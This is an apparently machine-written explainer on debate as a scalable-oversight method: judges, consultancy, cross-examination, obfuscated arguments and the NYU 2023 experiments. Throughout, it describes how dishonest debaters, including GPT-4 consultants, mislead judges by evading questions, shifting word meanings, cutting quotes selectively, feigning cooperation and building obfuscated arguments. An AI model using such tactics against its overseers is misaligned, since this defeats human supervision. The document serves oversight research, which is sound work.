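# Judges who question AI debaters and decide when the debate ends

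## How a debate is judged, and what a judge can do besides read

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people training them. Researchers have since run debates with people and with language models in every role. In some designs the judge only reads a finished transcript and rules on it, while in others the judge can question the debaters, ask for evidence, or decide when the debate ends.

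Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce what they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters can't tell good outputs from bad ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight is the general problem of keeping human supervision accurate as AI systems overtake their supervisors.

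### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues start by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can show a robot arm how to pick up a block. The same person could not steer a robot through a backflip, but can recognise a good one. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so a second system has to point it out. That criticism may itself be mistaken, and then somebody has to point that out too. In the hardest tasks, two systems criticise each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

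Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A person then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

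"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who had stopped the debate after Alice's objection would have wrongly chosen Alaska. The paper's design therefore doesn't let the judge end the debate on feeling sure, and continues it until one debater believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind and resigns.

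The exchange leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as Alaska's summers or the case for Hawaii. Irving and colleagues accept this because a strong debater always picks the most damaging reply available, so one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. An amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching a single game, without being able to evaluate the moves. (In an idealised version with perfect players, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far harder than any it could check alone.)

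People may be too easy to sway for debate to work. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one finished debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of these debates, a language model had rewritten one side's turns to include padding, jargon or logical fallacies, or to exploit the weight people give to whatever they hear first. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the doctored side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and the researchers had doctored truthful and untruthful sides equally often. This is a problem for the claim about lies, but the study's design makes it hard to say how big a problem. Liu and colleagues kept only doctored debates that had swayed at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opposing side's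 turns unchanged, so they measured how far rhetoric moves a reader when the opponent, whose job is to object to it, never does.

### Hidden stories and verified quotes

An experimenter who wants to test debate needs debaters who are ahead of the judge, and also needs to know which side is right. Systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed to replace "thinks better" with "knows more": show the debaters something that the judge cannot see. Researchers now call this set-up information asymmetry. In the 2018 experiment two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one of them had to lie about which digit it was. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest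 one on 88.9% of images. (The figures are not quite like for like, since the classifier chose among ten digits in one case and between two claims in the other. On the other hand, the liar got credit for a win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.)

Most later experiments hide a text instead of a picture, and the text usually comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Paid writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Five people then tried each question with only 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword, and three or five others read the whole text at their own pace. A question counted as hard if most of the timed group got it wrong but the untimed readers agreed on the answer. About half the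 questions were hard, and on those a majority vote of three new readers who had the text was right 89.1% of the time.

One QuALITY question, which *L-Eval* (2023) reprints, asks why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man named Tate. Without the story, nobody could tell that the right answer is that Syme felt he would collect a reward along the way, and not that he needed a way back to Earth, respected Tate, or had no plan for his life.

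Michael and colleagues used the hard questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both groups cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that made the best distractor. Because the stories are fiction, judges start with almost no basis for choosing. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening credence (the probability the judge gives to an answer at a given moment) was between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. The question and answers alone do help a little, since people who saw only these in the trial by Khan and colleagues were right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

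When the judge cannot see the story, a dishonest debater could simply make up a different one. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debates on QuALITY address it with verified quotes. A debater marks a passage as a quotation, software compares it with the story, and the judge sees it tagged as verified only if the match is exact. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes and the arguments each matter by removing one at a time. Compared with the normal setting, a language-model judge was less accurate with only arguments and more accurate with only quotes, which suggests that free prose mostly helps whoever is defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find them more natural to read. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters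 a turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation, so a round could reveal no more than about 1.8% of an average story.

The QuALITY test bed is still in use, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Its main weakness, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), is that it limits the judge artificially, because a future system would presumably surpass its supervisors in reasoning and not only in what it has read. When they ran debates on mathematics, logic and general knowledge with nothing hidden, a judge who heard the debate did little or no better than the same judge answering alone. Newer results without a hidden text are mixed. In one set-up of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85%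 to 90.40%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance). Findings from QuALITY are therefore best read as being about supervising someone who has seen evidence that you haven't.

### Consultancy, the protocol for comparison

To find out what the second debater contributes, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer. The experimenter assigns that answer at random, so it is right half the time, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding whether to believe it. The consultant gets twice the space of a debater, so the judge reads as much text per round in either protocol. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one system addresses one person who cannot tell whether it is being truthful.

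Ordinary consultancy may not be a fair baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues call it weak because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which real systems do not do. They add open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses this version. If debate beats ordinary consultancy, that shows that an opponent helps when the expert may well be lying, but not how much one would help when the expert is usually right.

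In consultancy, the consultant has no opponent, so the only pressure comes from the judge's questions. Khan and colleagues note that when a judge asks for contrary evidence and receives none, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is honest and no such evidence exists, or is dishonestly withholding it.

### Four powers

An interactive judge can address the debaters during the debate, with powers that depend on the design. For example, the debaters might disagree about why a lighthouse keeper in a story, stationed on a distant moon, refuses to board the relief ship. Debater A says she is hiding a stowaway, and Debater B says she does not trust the crew.

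The judge's mildest power is to ask for clarification. For example, the judge might write, "You keep calling the captain her brother. Is he family?" Debater A answers, "No, they served together, and the crew use it as a nickname." Debaters who have read the story easily forget what a judge who hasn't read it doesn't know, and they can answer a question like this in one sentence.

Demanding specific evidence makes lying harder. The judge writes, "Give me the lines where she first sees the ship, not a summary." Debater B replies with a verified quote: "She counted the portholes and put out the lamp." The wording of the demand matters, especially in consultancy. The judges who worked with Michael and colleagues found that asking for evidence on the other side may fail, because a dishonest consultant can answer that the story contains none. They thought it more promising to ask the consultant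 to extend a specific quote, by line number, and then explain it.

A judge can also tell the debaters which answer seems more likely and why. For example, the judge writes, "I'm at 70% for the stowaway, because nobody has explained the second bowl." Debater B answers, "The bowl was on the table before any ship landed, and here is the line." In the design by Michael and colleagues, the judge reports a credence on every turn and both debaters see it. This helps the honest debater address the judge's doubts, but it also shows the dishonest debater which doubts to work on.

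Ending the debate differs from the judge's other powers because it can deprive a debater of the chance to reply. A judge might write, "I'm at 90% for the stowaway, and I'm stopping here," just before Debater B can answer, "The stowaway left on the previous ship." This is the vacation problem again, and it is why the judge can't end the debate under the 2018 proposal. Michael and colleagues let the judge end it, and they penalize the judge slightly for each extra round so that debates don't continue until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

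Their design is the only one described so far that gives the judge all four powers. After each round, Khan and colleagues let the judge make a statement that both debaters can read, but every debate lasts three rounds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges weighed whether factual claims were true and could question either debater, also for three fixed rounds. The people in the detective-story experiment had none of these powers.

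### What to expect from questions

There is reason to expect questions to help, because judges know what they are unsure of and can ask the debaters to address it instead of leaving them to guess. Khan and colleagues expected this, since they call it surprising that judges were no more accurate in their interactive debates than in static ones, where the judge only reads.

The 2018 debate proposal implies an argument against having judges ask questions. If a fact would change the judge's mind, one of the two debaters can win by raising it, so the judge should not need to ask. Irving and colleagues come close to saying this when they compare debate with amplification, a training method in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for the system to answer. In its basic form, amplification works only if lying is harder than questioning a lie, and a person has to ask the questions.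 In debate, an opponent as capable as the liar asks them, so debate could work even when no person would think of the question that exposes the lie. On this view, the judge's questions do the same job as the opponent's, but less well.

The two expectations differ in what they assume the opponent knows. An opponent who has read the story and plays well can find the lie, but may not know that the judge is stuck on a bowl. Questions should therefore help when the debaters misread the judge or miss good evidence, and add very little otherwise. Consultancy has no opponent to make the questions redundant, so if questioning helps anywhere, it should help there.

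## Cross-examination by the opponent: OpenAI's human debates of 2019 and 2020

An opponent who knows the subject should ask better questions than the judge, and in 2019 a team at OpenAI wrote debate rules that had the opponent ask the questions. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup*, published early in 2020. They wanted rules under which an expert does best by answering a layperson honestly. They argue that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson would produce lazy and wrong answers, and that RLHF has the same problem. People played every part in the debates. The team reasoned that if no rules could make human experts helpful, it would probably be hard to train superhuman systems to be helpful as well.

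### Debates that went wrong

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought and little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level in a container when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and melting doesn't change the weight.) One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge could read the whole question but lacked the understanding needed to answer it. Kenton and colleagues find that experiments with hidden stories lack this kind of gap. The OpenAI team had also tried hidden texts, and preferred physics partly because it requires the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

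At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and paid online workers read the transcripts. The workers hurried, and the team also suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters, so they brought in better judges who could do so. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. This early result is discouraging for interactive judges, though Barnes and colleagues report it only as an observation and give no measurements.

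From then on, the OpenAI researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They ran most debates among themselves, looked for failures and changed the rules, instead of measuring small gains over a baseline. Their account is therefore much better evidence of how debates fail than of how much any particular rule helps.

Dishonest debaters mostly got away with evading questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them, or complaining that they were too vague to answer. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what varying density meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well when they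 framed the discussion by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making individually true claims. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that framing did worse than one who got to build a case.

### Smaller claims and slippery words

The team responded by narrowing the debate to a small point. In each round, both debaters write two to four supporting claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument and decides whether to concede or dispute the objections to their own. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on its last round, which should concern a narrow point. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

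Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with arithmetic. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. The dishonest debater defends five by claiming three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

"Between" is ambiguous here. If the honest debater disputes that there are two primes between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can include the endpoints and name 5 and 7. If the honest debater says that this counts 5 twice, the dishonest debater can reply that "between" leaves out the lower endpoint, so the ranges don't overlap. Each reply is reasonable by itself, and only someone who compares them can see the trick. The narrowing rules made such tricks easier because they separated a small claim from the context that fixed its meaning.

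When a phrase had only two possible meanings, the honest debater could just ask which one the other side intended. The physics debates were harder because a phrase could have more meanings than the debaters had room to separate. For example, if an iceberg contains a large air bubble, "the displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the ice and the air or only to the ice, and to the volume below the waterline or the water that the weight pushes aside. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge of the tub. When challenged on the spilling, this debater could say that "the iceberg" included the air, and when challenged on whether displacement increases, could say that it meant only the ice, more of which does end up under water. The honest debater could try to explain the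 switch to the judge, but in practice that didn't work reliably.

### Questioning a copy that has not seen the later debate

The team's answer was cross-examination, with these rules:

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier, which may be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous question.
2. In place of an argument, the debater writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
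3. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after writing that text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy knows nothing of what happened afterwards.
4. The debater can ask a moderate number of times, say ten, and choose which answer to show.
5. The judge sees the chosen question and answer, with a note of which debater was answering.

An operator can return a language model to an earlier point in a debate by rerunning it on only the text up to that point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate. The debater then asks the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and brings the answer back into the debate.

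In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using >, < and =. The copy doesn't know whether the honest debater will attack the count or the addition, so it can't choose the definition that would survive the attack. In the example by Barnes and colleagues, it defines the range as greater than 5 and at most 10. The ranges then fit together, but 7 is the only prime in the upper one. The honest debater therefore attacks the count, and the judge only has to decide whether that range contains one prime or two. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

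The dishonest debater might give different answers at different times, but the honest debater can keep asking questions until two answers conflict, then show the judge the conflict. The team tells judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught in a contradiction should lose.

The iceberg argument fails in the same way. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, an increase in displacement need not make the water spill, because the total may not have changed. If it says both, the iceberg as a whole doesn't sink lower, since the air escapes. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues are least sure about this last case, and think a debater might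 still get around the rules by mixing evasion and inconsistency.

They also make a theoretical case for cross-examination. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps, and the dishonest one describes the machine's memory at the start, the midpoint and the end. If the description of the midpoint were exact, the honest debater could see which half contains a mistake and dispute that half. After n halvings, the judge would have only one step to check. But when the memory is too large for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can describe the midpoint vaguely and defend either half.

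In cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent for particular digits of the midpoint. If the copies all answer from one midpoint, their answers are as useful as a midpoint written out in full. Otherwise, they will contradict each other. Cross-examination raises the limit on what ideal debaters can prove to a judge with modest computing power from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and NEXP includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

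Barnes and colleagues have the opponent ask the questions, rather than the judge, to save the judge's attention. Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the debater can ask ten questions and the judge needs to read only one exchange. The judge would also have trouble knowing what to ask. Somebody puzzled by floating ice is unlikely to suspect that "displacement" has several meanings, or to see which of them matters. The honest debater knows what to ask because the design assumes that both debaters are copies of one model and can predict each other's answers. This is a stronger version of the 2018 proposal's argument that the opponent makes the judge's questions unnecessary, and it depends on the opponent knowing the other debater this well.

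The team supported this with theory and several worked cases in which cross-examination seemed promising, but they did not compare judges' accuracy with and without it.

### Human teams and the readers' objections

Nobody can copy a person partway through a debate, so the researchers proposed two substitutes. The first relies on good faith. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters go back to the round in question, the answerer commits to a meaning, and they replay the debate from there. The second, which the researchers had not yet tried, uses teams of two. While A and B debate, their partners A* and B* wait outside. If A suspects that B has tailored an answer to later events, A can challenge it. B* then reads the debate only up to the disputed text and answers the same question. A* reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which came from B*. A correct guess wins the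 debate for A's team.

Commenters soon pointed out that A* can guess right half the time by chance, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge even when B has done nothing wrong. For instance, a team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% with a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate outright. A challenge also shows the partner the whole debate, which might be useful in itself. If each debate allows only one challenge, a dishonest team might use it early to deprive the honest team of it.

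Another commenter agreed that the gamble was a fatal flaw and proposed a fix. A would ask a yes-or-no question, B and B* would both answer it, and A would win if their answers differed. This removes the gamble, because honest teammates should agree. But the same commenter pointed out that A could ask something so obscure that honest teammates would disagree. Someone else noted that B and B* could also agree to say yes to everything. One suggestion was to reverse the question at random for one of them. Someone replied that A could word the question so that "yes" helps A's side, and the thread didn't settle the matter.

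The gamble comes from guessing, which only the human version needs. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a team version without guessing in *Debate update*. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the questions directly, so debaters have a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

Other objections apply to language models as well. One reader doubted that copies know what each other knows, since two copies of the same person given different puzzles would each concentrate on their own. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal computation as well as their design, like one model consulted twice, but was unsure about such details. Barnes and colleagues were concerned that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its other copies.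 They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own strategy, and that training might be unstable as a result.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination works on the assumption that the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. That assumption failed in a debate about two pipes squirting water, in which Barnes played both sides. She believed the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. She could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was mistaken.

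In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do this deliberately on every physics question they were studying. They called the result an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither debater can locate. To build one, the debater chooses a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues that it is true and that it implies the false answer, and then defends both of those steps in the same way.

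Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer and A a statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting each claim again with another even-chance statement gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims, one of them false. The debate follows only one branch, so an honest debater who has to guess at every split would reach the false claim about once in a thousand debates.

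Cross-examination catches people who change their answers depending on the attack, but here the dishonest debater doesn't need to. The copies can answer every question consistently, and even truthfully, because they don't know where the mistake is either. A judge asking the questions would run into the same problem.

Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about physics questions, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. An error in any one of many claims could invalidate the whole argument. One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from experience with similar problems, which is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

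That leaves arguments short enough to check in full, and arguments that are wrong only if they contain many errors, so random checks would probably find one. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions rest on neither kind, and had no solution to this problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't do this better than chance, so lying earns nothing on average. The price is that the method rejects some true answers, namely those whose only available arguments are unstable, in that small changes in the probabilities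 could overturn the conclusion. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.)

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), but she doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020. For instance, a proof that needs every step to be correct is unstable in the protocol's sense. Tests with language models have only begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on QuALITY questions under this protocol, and the accuracy of the smallest model as estimator stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. They don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training teaches a model, and they think the models' small size is only part of the explanation. The experiment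 also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

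## Judges who speak in every round: the New York University debates of 2023

The OpenAI team left the questioning to the opponent, partly to save the judge's attention. In 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University instead had the judge speak in every round. They ran 413 debates and consultancies this way, all with human judges. They also published 28 complete transcripts, in which readers can follow the judge's questions, the answers, and how far the judge's credence moved.

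### The protocol

The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The researchers wanted skilled people to stand in for future AI systems that argue better than the models of the time. They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which gave four conditions: debate between people, debate between two copies of GPT-4, consultancy with a person, and consultancy with GPT-4.

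After reading the question and the two answers, the judge posts a credence and any first thoughts. Both debaters then write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, so that neither can frame the story first and the dishonest debater has to invent an account before reading the honest debater's. Next, the judge comments and posts a new credence, Debater A replies, and then Debater B replies. This repeats until the judge ends the debate. The judge sees the two replies only once both are in, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away.

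The judge and each debater have 750 characters a turn, and a consultant has 1,500, of which up to 500 can be verified quotes. Each quote has two numbers marking where it starts and ends in the story, and the judge's screen lists all the quotes in story order. The numbers let a judge who has never seen the story ask for a particular passage.

The researchers told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The 2018 proposal relies on judges ruling against anyone caught lying, but the researchers did not give that instruction, because human debaters sometimes misread a story and a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. Judges mostly punished obvious lies anyway. They learned the correct answer after each session, and the group met regularly to go over sessions that had gone wrong, so the results describe trained judges. They were also ranked on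 a leaderboard by a scoring rule that rewards honest credences.

### Pilots with a silent judge

Before settling on this design, the researchers tried debates in which the judge said nothing. They played all the parts themselves, and the two debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had satisfied the judge on a point, so an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes misunderstood something basic about the story, and nobody corrected them. The debates also tended to end too early, because the honest debater overestimated the strength of the case so far. Michael and colleagues think this may be an example of the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something that you know.

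In all of these failures, the debaters didn't know enough about what the judge was thinking. A posted credence would give them some of that information even if the judge never asked a question. A debater who sees 50% after producing a supposedly decisive quote knows that the quote has not convinced the judge. But debaters can't learn what the judge has misunderstood unless the judge writes something.

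The pilots are, however, weak evidence for having judges ask questions. The researchers report them as observations, without accuracy figures, and the pilots differed from the final design both in who ended the debate and in whether the judge spoke. The early endings count equally against silent judges and against letting debaters decide when to stop, as the 2018 proposal does.

### Accuracy, and the missing condition

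| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Information per round (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 |

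The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in the correct answer divided by the opening one, so a judge who goes from 50% to certainty in the right answer gains one bit. The figures are tiny because one confident mistake cancels almost six confident successes. Going from 50% to 99% in the correct answer gains 0.99 bits, while going from 50% to 1% loses 5.6. Judges in consultancy were right about three times in four, but by this measure they learned almost nothing per round.

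Judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates between people than in consultancies with people. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges). The conditions also ran at different times. Debates between people began in February 2023, consultancies in June and sessions with GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed in between. The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions in the dataset are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

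Consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters combined, but their judges were still less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to rely on quotation because a judge can't trust their unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent doesn't refute it. In the sessions between people, an opponent who had read the same story seems to have helped the judge more than extra quotation did.

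With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had appeared before, compared with 3% in debates between people. Later work suggests that the lack of difference was specific to the models of the time. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where weaker models judged strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, provided the judge was above a certain level of ability. People judging AI debaters have since also done better with debate than with consultancy, by 4 to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

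None of this says how much the judge's questions contributed. In all four main conditions the judge could speak in every round, and no condition silenced the judge. The comparison between debate and consultancy therefore measures what an opponent adds for a judge who can already ask questions. To measure what questions add for a judge who already has an opponent to listen to, the researchers would have needed debates with a silent judge, on the same stories and with the same participants. (They do say that questioning makes consultancy a stronger baseline, which implies that they expected it to help there.)

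Comparing these debates with the same group's earlier experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's questions. In the earlier experiments, people debated QuALITY questions for one or two turns, the judge could not interact, and debate did not improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues list the judge's questions as one likely reason their own debates worked better. But they also list the longer debates, in which any claim might still be answered, and the fact that their judges could not see the story, whereas the earlier judges had 90 seconds to skim it. Khan and colleagues later ran debates with and without a questioning judge as separate conditions.

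The variation between judges suggests that questioning is a skill. Judges' accuracy varied far more in consultancies with GPT-4 than in any other condition, and the outcome of those sessions depended almost entirely on what the judge thought to ask. In debates between people, by contrast, the better half of the judges all reached at least 90% accuracy.

### What the judges learned to ask

The participants collected their advice in the feedback sessions. Most of it concerns consultancy, where judges have no opposing debater to help them. Nobody measured how often each technique succeeded, but it is fairly clear why one might expect the techniques to work and how to get around them.

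A verified quote can't be false, so a dishonest consultant who relies on one usually depends on where it is cut off. The judge can ask for all the text between two numbered positions, so that the consultant no longer chooses where the quote begins and ends. This doesn't hurt an honest consultant, because the surrounding text will normally support the same answer. A dishonest one can shorten the passage, skip part of it or claim there isn't enough space, but the judge will be able to see the gap in the numbering. Asking the consultant to explain the extra text may then produce a contradiction.

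The judges also suggested asking for passages that the consultant had not touched, chosen at random if necessary, or for one passage from the beginning of the story and one from the end. These spot checks are unlikely to succeed, since even the full quotation allowance covers so little of the story.

The judge can write out how the events might have gone if the other answer were right, and ask the consultant to reply. Both honest and dishonest consultants will then try harder to find evidence against the judge's account. If the consultant is honest, that evidence probably exists. A dishonest consultant has to argue against an account that is at least partly true, and every false statement about the plot gives the judge one more thing to check. But the judge is guessing, and if some detail is wrong, a dishonest consultant can refute that detail and appear to have refuted the other answer.

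A judge can learn more by asking a consultant for evidence against the other answer than for evidence in its favour. A consultant asked for evidence in its favour can reply that there is none, which tells the judge nothing. If the judge asks for a passage that rules the other answer out, the same reply counts against the consultant. An honest consultant can often produce such a passage, but a dishonest one would have to find a passage that contradicts the correct answer.

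**Asking an AI for a summary** can expose a lie. A person defending the wrong answer knows to slant the summary, but GPT-4 often didn't, and the judges attributed this to how developers train such models. They found that asking it about the other answer also exposed the lie. Of the four techniques, this one seems the least likely to work on better models, because it depends on the model failing to carry its lie into everything it writes.

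Even when questioning works, the judge has to recognize that it has. One GPT-4 consultant had to argue that a man never leaves his apartment building because someone has locked him in. The correct answer is that he fears radiation. When the judge asked for a summary, GPT-4 wrote that fear of radiation after a war had isolated the building, and the judge's credence in the correct answer immediately rose to 99%. But the judge kept asking questions, mostly requests for new evidence. When the judge pointed out that the summary conceded the radiation, GPT-4 replied that radiation was part of the background and that the immediate cause was a spy who had seized the elevator. Six answers after the summary, the judge settled on the wrong answer with 80% credence.

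The same sessions also taught participants who played dishonest consultants to act cooperative, especially once the judge became suspicious, and to offer a little evidence for the other side instead of denying that there was any. Judges warned one another not to believe a consultant just for engaging with their questions.

### The same question with and without an opponent

In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov and his American rival, Colonel James, have surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The researchers printed this question because the debate judge got it right and the consultancy judge got it wrong, so it can't show how common that difference is.

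The judge began by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.5. The honest debater quoted a report that two Cubans had been arrested with a cache of small arms and blamed a "fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States. The judge then lowered the probability to 0.3, saying that the honest debater had not mentioned arms, although the quote did mention them.

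The judge then asked the honest debater what an ambulance had to do with the plot and whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater for the whole conversation with the Cubans. The honest debater corrected the mistake about the arms, quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and explained that he needed the ambulance to swap places with Colonel James. The dishonest debater quoted a later part of the conversation instead of the part the judge had asked for. The judge apologised for the mistake and moved to 0.6.

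In the same comment, the judge asked the honest debater to show how Pashkov framed the Cubans and repeated the demand for the missing conversation. The honest debater pointed out that the conversation came before the arrests, and quoted Pashkov leaving an invoice he had stolen from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car. The dishonest debater then quoted the start of the conversation, in which Pashkov sits down at the Cubans' table and slips an invoice into his pocket. The judge's demand for the surrounding text had made the dishonest debater confirm the theft that the honest debater's account depended on. The judge became 99% confident in the honest debater's answer and ended the debate, explaining that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested it.

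It is hard to say how much of this was due to the questions. Correcting the judge's slip about the arms took only a comment, since any honest debater who knew of the slip would have pointed it out. A debater quoted the invoice in reply to a direct request, but a good debater might well have quoted it without being asked.

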